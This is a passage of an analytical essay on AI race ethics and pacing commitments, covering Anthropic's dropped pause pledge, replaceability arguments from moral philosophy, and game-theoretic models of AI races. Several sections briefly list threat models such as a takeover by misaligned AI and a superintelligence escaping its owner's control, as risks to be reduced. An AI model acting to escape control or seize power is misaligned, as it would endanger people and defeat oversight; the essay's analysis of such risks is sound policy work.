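Some critics suspect that a company asking for a slowdown is protecting its business. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June essay as it prepared to go public. When Amodei asked for tougher regulation the same month, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that he had a large economic stake in the AI race and that his fears conveniently crushed his competition.

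The objection has some force because a slowdown may keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic was offering to halt its own most lucrative work, and companies are unlikely to agree to a slowdown that ruins them. A good test of the proposal is whether its rules would bind Anthropic as tightly as anyone else. Embedded evaluators pass this test, since Anthropic accepted them first. Limits on progress might fail it if they let the leaders keep improving their products while a newcomer could not catch up.

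Vague wording is another problem. Anthropic's "we expect that we would" is weaker than "we will", and the company decides what counts as a "significant lead" or a "strong argument". Anthropic can reply that the precise thresholds it set in 2023 proved hard to apply. That excuses some vagueness about which models are dangerous, but an independent judge could still decide whether a company had met a loosely worded condition. Anthropic now accepts outside review in some circumstances, but Williams and Freund complain that it will be "grading its own homework" in all others.

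Nobody can enforce a promise that a company is free to rewrite, and Anthropic rewrote its own before the condition for a pause was met. The defence of such promises is that a company loses trust by breaking a public promise, which matters if it recruits people on its reputation for safety. Anthropic lost some trust in February, but its share sale in November still set a record. That suggests the penalty was closer to the 4 than to the 20 in the invented example.

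### What had happened by December 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could help with verification, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". As reported, its terms concern how companies supervise themselves and set no conditions for when anyone must slow down.

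Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls it simply an AI dialogue. The dialogue doesn't commit either side to slow down, but Amodei's third step could begin there. Reporting incidents may also help each side learn to check the other's claims, but neither government has yet said what it would give up if the other did the same.

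OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. That is some evidence for the race to the top, though a promise to admit evaluators is easier to copy than the access itself. Amodei had named METR as a possible evaluator, and outsiders need measurements like METR's November finding on Anthropic's speed to check a promise to slow down. But that finding does not establish that METR's staff had the ongoing, employee-like access Anthropic had promised, and it gives no information about conditions inside OpenAI. Both companies also held back some training that year without waiting for a rival to do the same.

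## Is it an excuse that someone else would do it?

A company that promises to stop only when its rivals stop still has to justify continuing in the meantime. It usually answers that its rivals would build the technology anyway. Taking part might be wrong even if that is true and the company would build a safer version. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1970s, mostly with weapons research in mind.

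### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will probably push the research harder, which is partly why he wants George to have it.

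George should accept the job according to utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's happiness. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams says utilitarians must find this answer obvious, but he thinks it is wrong.

Williams criticizes an idea he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then have to answer for the other chemist's research as if it were his own. Williams objects that this ignores the other chemist's own intentions. George's refusal would give that man an opportunity but would not make him take it.

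Williams focuses on whose purposes an action serves. He doesn't rely on the difference between acting and standing by, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. A utilitarian would have him treat it as one satisfaction among many, and set it aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice leads to the best outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and deepest beliefs.

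A utilitarian might try to account for this by counting George's guilt among the harms of accepting. Williams thinks that would be inconsistent, because if accepting is right, then by utilitarian standards the guilt is irrational and should count for little or nothing. Counting it this way also misdescribes George, whose revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong and is not just an unpleasant feeling, like a headache.

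In Williams's other example, Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, so he does not think people may always refuse to do harm themselves.

He only begins to explain why the two cases differ, suggesting that it may matter that Jim can see the people at risk. They differ in other ways too. Jim would certainly save nineteen people, the one he shot would have died anyway, and the captives are begging him to accept. George would spend years working on weapons in the hope of slowing a programme down, and its possible victims cannot tell him what they want. Like Jim, an AI company hopes to save many lives, but its success is as uncertain as George's.

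### When one person makes no difference

Jonathan Glover has more sympathy for the utilitarian answer. His 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) starts with how much the weapons scientist's excuse would permit. Someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for a police state, so if the excuse works for George, it seems to work for killers and torturers too. Yet Glover finds the excuse very hard to refute if consequences determine whether an act is right or wrong.

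He therefore separates cases in which one person makes no difference from cases in which the difference is too small to notice. A candidate who is going to lose an election by 300 votes will lose whether or not one more supporter votes. In a power shortage, however, one household that leaves a heater on may make the whole community's blackout last a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody will notice, but every additional heater makes the blackout longer.

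Glover shows why such tiny effects count by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel too guilty to do the same again, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes he has done no harm. But the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch.

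This answers the engineer who says that one person among thousands contributes too little to matter. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous technology forward by a thousand days, each is responsible for about a day. But it does not answer George, who makes a different argument. He claims that someone else would do at least as much harm if he stayed away, as if another bandit were waiting to take the beans he left.

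Glover answers that claim by pointing to less obvious consequences. George might find useful research to do instead, whereas the man who wants the weapons job probably would not. Accepting the job would make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value George's opinion, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. If he refused, he could also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and tried to work just hard enough to avoid dismissal, he would have to deceive his employer every day. Glover doubts that people can easily confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

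Some of these effects are what Glover calls spirals, in which each person's action makes others more likely to do the same. When people start selling a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, one chemist's refusal may make it easier for the next to refuse. It is hard to predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go, so the possibility of one is a reason to doubt the certainty that refusing would change nothing, though it doesn't show that refusing would change much.

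Glover accepts that the excuse is sometimes valid. An obscure scientist, whose example nobody will follow, may have a large family and almost no chance of other work. If someone else would certainly do the research, that scientist may do more good by taking the job. George's circumstances are similar.

Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of the act must include every fact that affects the outcome. George would have to ask what would happen if every chemist took such a job when an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take it. The research would go ahead much as before, as George originally said.

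Glover also replies to Williams. The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires the courage of this stance but distrusts it as a general principle, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar, her only good deed. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

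The story is a fair warning to Jim, who would be protecting his own virtue if he refused, while nineteen people he could have saved died. It is a weaker objection to George's refusal, because it is much less certain that anyone would suffer from it.

### The job the other chemist leaves

William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied this reasoning to careers in general in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had not taken the job, the next applicant would have saved nine, so she saves only one extra life a week. She might do more good by earning a high salary elsewhere and giving most of it away, since the person who would otherwise have held that job would probably donate very little.

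MacAskill extends this to some jobs that do harm. An engineer who joins an oil company adds nothing to its emissions if another engineer would have done the same work, and her donations may do a lot of good. He does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, whose deepest commitments rule out the job. But he thinks many people have no such commitment, or would drop it if they saw that the job served what they really cared about. Friedrich Engels, for example, supported Karl Marx by working at a capitalist firm he hated.

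Williams gives no figures for George, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the zealous chemist would do 100 units of harm a year in the weapons job, and George would do 60. Counting only that job, George would prevent 40 units a year by accepting. But the other chemist may already have a job. If he takes the weapons job, someone will replace him in his current one, and if George takes it, the other chemist will stay where he is. The totals below cover both jobs.

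| The job the zealous chemist would leave | Total harm if George refuses | Total harm if George accepts | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 less harm |
| A second weapons laboratory, where he does 100 units of harm and his successor would do 50 | 150 | 160 | 10 more harm |
| A vaccine laboratory, where he prevents 30 units of harm and his successor would prevent 10 | 90 | 30 | 60 less harm |

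In the second row, George makes things worse by taking the job, even though he does less harm in it than the other man would. The other man, a dangerous chemist, stays at his current laboratory, which would otherwise have replaced him with a half-hearted one. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". Each replacement leaves a job for somebody else to fill, so comparing George only with the man who would take his place can give the wrong answer.

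The figures are also based on the assumption that the laboratory is certain to fill the post. If the zealous chemist is the only other candidate, and there is an even chance that he accepts, George's refusal leads to an expected 50 units of harm, which is less than the 60 George would do. With these numbers, and no other job to consider, George should accept only if he is more than 60 per cent sure that the other chemist would take his place.

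In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill and Todd co-founded, put less weight on replaceability than it had before. It warned that people who use replaceability to argue that a job has little impact usually need a much more detailed analysis. It also said that someone who suits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. The charity was thinking mainly of useful jobs, but the point applies to harmful ones too. An exceptionally good weapons chemist is harder to replace than an average one, so the excuse that someone else would do the work is weakest for the people a laboratory most wants to hire.

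George must also remain half-hearted. MacAskill admits that people who take a job for altruistic reasons may come to think like their colleagues. If George grew to enjoy the work and did it as well as the other chemist would have, the 40 units in the first row would disappear.

### Why a substitute does not cancel complicity

Even if the figures favour accepting, many philosophers would still distinguish between doing harm and failing to prevent it. George would be doing harm if he accepted, but failing to prevent some harm by another man if he refused. Most people think the duty not to do harm is stronger, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others.

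MacAskill accepts that restriction but says it often doesn't apply when someone else would take the person's place. The surgeon kills someone who would otherwise have lived, whereas Jim makes nobody worse off because the man he shoots would have died anyway. MacAskill suggests asking whether everyone an employee might harm would want her to take the job if they understood the situation, and he thinks they would in the oil engineer's case.

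His best historical case is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately produced fewer munitions than another manager would have. His case is a convincing counterexample to the view that working inside an evil enterprise is always wrong. But a company that hopes to lead a technological race can't follow Schindler's example, because it has to run its business well.

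Complicity means taking part in a wrong that someone else commits. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they join in, whether or not their own part changes the result. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) extends this to people who participate knowingly, even if they contribute nothing to the harm. On either view, George can be blamed for joining a wrong that would have happened without him, so he cannot excuse himself by pointing to his replacement.

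Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that complicity requires a causal contribution, but not one that changes the outcome. They imagine four marksmen who shoot the same victim. If any one of them had not fired, the other three bullets would still have killed him. But if the other three guns had jammed, the fourth man's shot would have decided whether the victim died. That possibility makes each shot "potentially essential", so no marksman can excuse himself by pointing to the others. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their theory, gives the example of a sniper with a back-up assassin. Nobody would think the sniper innocent because the other man was ready to shoot.

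George's private opposition to the weapons would not clear him of complicity either. *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* explains that Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity requires a person to knowingly contribute to a wrong, but not to share the wrongdoer's purpose.

Katz objects that a causal definition brings back the original problem. If one customer's purchase has no effect on a harmful company, it is hard to say what the customer has contributed. This problem is serious for shoppers but less so for George, who would be doing the research himself.

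Still, complicity counts against an action without always ruling it out. An aid worker may be right to pay a warlord to get food to a starving town, even though the payment helps the warlord. The theories of complicity therefore refute the claim that George's part doesn't count because somebody else would have played it, but they leave open the argument that he should accept because he would prevent more harm than he caused.

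### Selling arms

Glover's other example is the sale of British arms to South Africa under apartheid, which its defenders justified by saying that other countries would sell if Britain didn't. This is a weaker defence than George's, because George would at least slow the research down, while British rifles are as deadly as any other country's. The sale benefited British companies and their workers, and the people whom the South African police were likely to shoot had no reason to ask Britain to make it.

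The claim may also be only partly true. Another supplier might charge more or deliver later. If a government can afford 100 armoured cars from Britain, or 80 from the next cheapest country, a British sale puts 20 more on the streets, even though someone else would certainly have sold some.

If five countries can supply everything the buyer wants, each can truthfully say its refusal would change nothing. All five may keep selling for that reason, though together they could stop the trade. Lepora and Goodin's marksmen are in the same position. But the excuse gets weaker each time a country drops out, and the last seller cannot use it.

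The history of arms sales to South Africa gives some support to both sides. After Britain restricted its sales in 1964, France became the main supplier, much as the sellers would have predicted. But in 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo binding on all member states, and France voted for it. The embargo did not disarm South Africa, which went on to make more of its own weapons. Still, France's willingness to sell had been a policy that governments could change.

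A country that sells while others hold back also takes advantage of them. Glover thinks fairness matters when one person's refusal to help makes the work harder for everyone else, as when a man stops pushing a car that others are pushing uphill. An exporter that sells anyway does something similar, because the others have given up sales to keep weapons from the buyer and their sacrifice now achieves less.

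### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had to answer colleagues who said that his refusal would change nothing. In May 1985 the US government office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, asked him to join a panel advising on its software. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988). He did not oppose military work and had advised the armed forces for more than a decade. But after two weeks of writing position papers, he was convinced that the system could not work.

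Parnas resigned on 28 June, and his letter came with eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software. He published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing," he said.

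Colleagues replied that the government had made its decision and would spend the money whether or not he took part. Parnas compared this to littering. One person who stops will not clean up the streets, but the streets will never be clean unless individuals decide to stop. He argued that if everyone who knew the shield would not work refused to help, there would be no programme.

Karnofsky accepts this reasoning about litter but thinks it fails where too few others want to stop. Too few wanted to stop work on missile defence, and enough scientists took the money for the programme to continue without Parnas. But his case for not taking part did not depend entirely on what they did. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) explained that he believed the public was being misled and did not want to participate in a fraud. It would still have been dishonest for him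 to mislead the public even if somebody else was willing to do it.

The government could not replace his testimony as easily as it could fill his seat on the panel. Newspapers in the United States, Canada and Europe covered the resignation, and his military record made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist. His choice was also easier than George's. He gave up consulting fees but kept his university post, and because he thought the shield would never work, he had little reason to fear what a more zealous replacement might build.

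### Justification and excuse

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023).

He was right to call it an excuse. The philosopher J. L. Austin explained the difference between justifications and excuses in a 1956 lecture, "A Plea for Excuses". People who justify an action accept responsibility for it but deny that it was wrong, while people who excuse it admit that it was wrong, or at least unfortunate, but deny that they were fully responsible. George offers a justification if he says he took the job to keep out a more dangerous chemist, and an excuse if he says he shouldn't have taken it but was desperate to help his children.

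Hinton said only that AI would have arrived without him. He did not claim to have kept a worse scientist out of the field or to have made AI safer. His claim is probably true in the long run, but few researchers shared his faith in neural networks for much of his career, so he may have brought the technology forward by some years.

Taken strictly as an excuse, "somebody else would have done it" is weak. Good excuses, such as ignorance or a threat, show why it was hard to do the right thing. George's poverty made it hard for him to refuse, but the other chemist's ambition did not. If anything, a willing substitute makes it easier to leave, because the employer has less reason to stop anyone from leaving. The thought that someone else would have done it can still console Hinton, since it suggests that the world is not much worse for what he did, but it does not settle whether he should have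 done it.

The fact that someone else would do it can help to justify an action, but only if that person would do more harm and the action isn't wrong for some other reason, such as dishonesty. People may still disagree about how to judge the person who made the choice. Glover distinguishes between judging actions and judging character, so he could admire Jim for being unable to shoot and still think that he should have done it. Someone could also think that George was wrong to take the job but blame him very little.

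People who rely on a justification have to keep checking the facts behind it. George should look for other work if the zealous chemist changes career, or if he becomes just as zealous. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project when his reason for joining it, the fear of a German bomb, no longer held. An AI company that says it must build because its rivals are more reckless has to compare itself with those rivals as they are now, not as they were when it was founded. Its employees have to judge their own jobs separately because, as Carlsmith argues, a job can do good even at a company that does harm.

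## When joining a race lowers the risk and when it raises it

A company that says it makes the world safer by competing with more reckless rivals needs to estimate four numbers. Let q be the chance of disaster if a careless builder wins the race, and r the chance if the careful company wins. Let w be the careful company's chance of winning if it joins, and d any other risk that its joining adds, for example by making everyone hurry.

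If the company stays out, the risk is q. If it joins, the risk is (1 − w)q + wr + d. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

w(q − r) > d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 30 per cent, r is 20 per cent and w is 25 per cent. The company then has a one-in-four chance of replacing a 30 per cent risk with a 20 per cent risk. This lowers the expected risk by 2.5 percentage points, so the company should stay out if joining adds more danger (d) than that. This calculation assumes that the race ends once somebody wins. Any danger from the loser's AI counts towards d.

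| Case | q | r | w | Most danger that joining may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 20% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| The careful company is much safer | 30% | 5% | 25% | 6.25 points |
| The careful company is barely safer | 30% | 28% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| The careful company is the favourite | 30% | 20% | 60% | 6 points |
| The rival is nearly as careful | 22% | 20% | 25% | 0.5 points |

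Builders tend to think the gap between q and r is large. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to zero, because they expect any builder to lose control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason why it may be small. They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Better alignment directly prevents only the first. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the total risk would be about 22.6 per cent. A company that halved only the risk of a takeover would reduce the total to about 20.6 per cent.

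The gap also depends on which rival the careful company beats. The value of q should be the risk from the rival that would otherwise have won, which may not be the most reckless one. A careful American company that mostly takes the lead from another fairly careful American company belongs in the last row of the table, even if a far more dangerous developer is some way behind both.

The sharpest disagreement is over d. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. In the starting case, if the hurry raised both q and r by three points, joining would raise the overall risk. But d can also be negative. If the careful company's example cut its rival's risk from 30 to 26 per cent, the overall risk would fall by three points, because the rival still wins three times out of four.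 If both effects occurred, they would cancel out, and joining would again lower the risk by 2.5 points.

The four numbers also affect one another. The careful company could double its chance of winning to 50 per cent by testing less, but if that raised its own risk from 20 to 26 per cent, the benefit of joining would fall from 2.5 percentage points to two.

### How competition makes teams less careful

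*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team will trade for speed. The report became a journal article in 2016, and later models of AI races build on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

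A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, a talented team can win with full precautions, and when μ is low, almost any team can win by skimping on safety.

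Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 have chosen the same safety level, s, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains sε. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s is one half. Neither team then wants to change its safety level, a stable outcome called a Nash equilibrium.

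The race ends in disaster half the time, even though both teams know the exact risk and neither wants a disaster. A single team would take every precaution, so the competition creates all of the danger. More generally, when n teams know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. A third identical team would raise the risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

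The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. For example, when enmity (e) is 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) is 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

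More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks too. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach the agreements that would end the race. In this model, the outside evaluators that some propose putting into AI companies should confirm that a company is keeping its safety promises without telling its rivals how capable its AI is.

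Every team in the model has the same motives, and the race alone determines how careful each one is, so no team represents a careful company in the usual sense. The paper does not consider what would happen if one of the two teams publicly committed itself to complete safety, but this can be worked out from its assumptions. If the rival believes the commitment, it can take more care itself. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the rival's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The committed team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

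That supports fixed promises, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, if rivals believe them. It doesn't show that the committed team should have joined the race, because if it had stayed out, its rival would have had no one to race and the risk in this model would have been zero. A careful newcomer lowers the risk only if the others would be reckless even without it.

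### Why racing can look like the only choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler model for rival countries. They describe how the choice looks to advocates of racing, who make the four assumptions about national self-interest set out earlier. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

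If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, which makes it A's dominant strategy. The same is true of B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs in three steps. They warn readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs, not their size.

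| Version | Both hold back | Only I race | Both race | Only I hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race risks catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At first, the risk of catastrophe makes a mutual race worse but doesn't change the decision, because each country still gets more by racing, whatever the other does. After the second change, a country that expects its rival to hold back neither gains nor loses by racing. The final change produces an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma.

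The result depends heavily on that last step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify it by saying that cooperation would reduce the risk of war as well as the risks from AI. An advocate of racing could reject that claim and accept everything else. But the same conclusion follows more directly from the fact that a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so its payoff ought to fall as well. If it fell from 3 to 2, holding back together would be better than racing alone, even without any special benefits from cooperation.

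A mutual race might even be worse than defeat, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside. If both countries got −1 from racing together, and the other payoffs stayed as the advocates describe them, the result would be a game of chicken. A country that was sure its rival would race should then hold back, because defeat (0) is better than a mutual race (−1). But each country would also have a reason to look reckless, to convince its rival that it would never hold back.

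In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, the technology consultant Dasdan (2025) argues that racing remains the dominant strategy in AI. He cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. The example shows how fast an arms race can move. But a drone does not threaten to destroy the army that launches it, so the example is evidence about the first matrix, not about a race in which the winner may die too.

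Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no country is in that situation, because racing gives a rival a reason to race. This effect also belongs in d, and treating the rival's behaviour as fixed leaves it out.

### When the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They accept two of these beliefs for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

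If China believed that the United States was about to gain permanent power over it, it would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished its AI project. It might use hackers or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard with such a large project. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security could stop China from stealing the technology and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

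They argue similarly that a system able to defeat every army in the world would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and that the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would make the system harder to control.

Katzke and Futerman's last argument is that the few officials or executives in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. They think this could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect. If they are right, the difference between an American victory and a Chinese one is smaller than it looks, and so is the benefit of racing.

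They concede that racing can still be rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which would be equally bad for the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival should build. But the margin is thin, and if the chance of provoking an equally disastrous war added 11 percentage points to the risk of building, stopping would be safer.

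The risk of such a war is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research, especially if its leaders see superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

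Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With the final payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, that chance would have to be more than one in three. These fractions are not estimates, because none of these authors measured the payoffs. But they illustrate that a country needs less trust in its rival when it has more to gain from both holding back.

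The argument is aimed at people who expect superintelligence to bring military domination. It is much weaker against someone who only wants the United States to keep a general lead in technology, since Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't show what to do once a race has begun, because neither country then gains by stopping alone.

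### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, try to calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before holding back was in a country's own interest. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is another author, so the paper is not independent support for his earlier work.

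Two countries each choose between racing and pausing. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the racer wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no risk. Four quantities determine what each country should do.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
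- The cost of disaster, C, counts a safe victory as 1, so a C of 5 means a loss five times as large as that gain.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh a head start.

A country can face two thresholds. Above the lower one, it should pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it should pause even if its rival races. If L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice, s is the safety of racing (0.85) and B is (1 − s)/σ, the thresholds are:

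Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ W × L × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ s × W × L × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these values of C:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
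| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if they rate the harm from a disaster below 1.6 ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9 ("Trust"), each should do what the other does. Above 8.9 ("Safe Harmony"), each should pause whatever the other does. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Uncertainty does too, because a country that cuts corners can't be confident of winning.

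Unequal countries can end up in a fourth situation, "Subversion". Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If the cost of disaster is 2, the leader should pause even if the other country races, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids causing a disaster itself. The country behind should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Supporters of the worse-actor argument fear this outcome, but the leader would do worse by racing.

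These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks that a disaster means extinction. A country that considered extinction ten times as bad as a safe victory is good would exceed them all. But the thresholds depend on the size of the risk. If racing carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster instead of 15, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

A bigger problem is that a pause in this model is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to the prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants. When both countries pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Under a prohibition, nobody would win while it lasted. Modeling a pause this way makes pausing look better than it would be if nobody knew how to build superintelligence safely at any speed.

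The model also leaves out how the race develops over time. Each country chooses once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds, so the loser cannot later build a dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also expect that a third competitor would make a pause harder to sustain. Their model treats each country as a single rational player, though an American president has to think about the next election.

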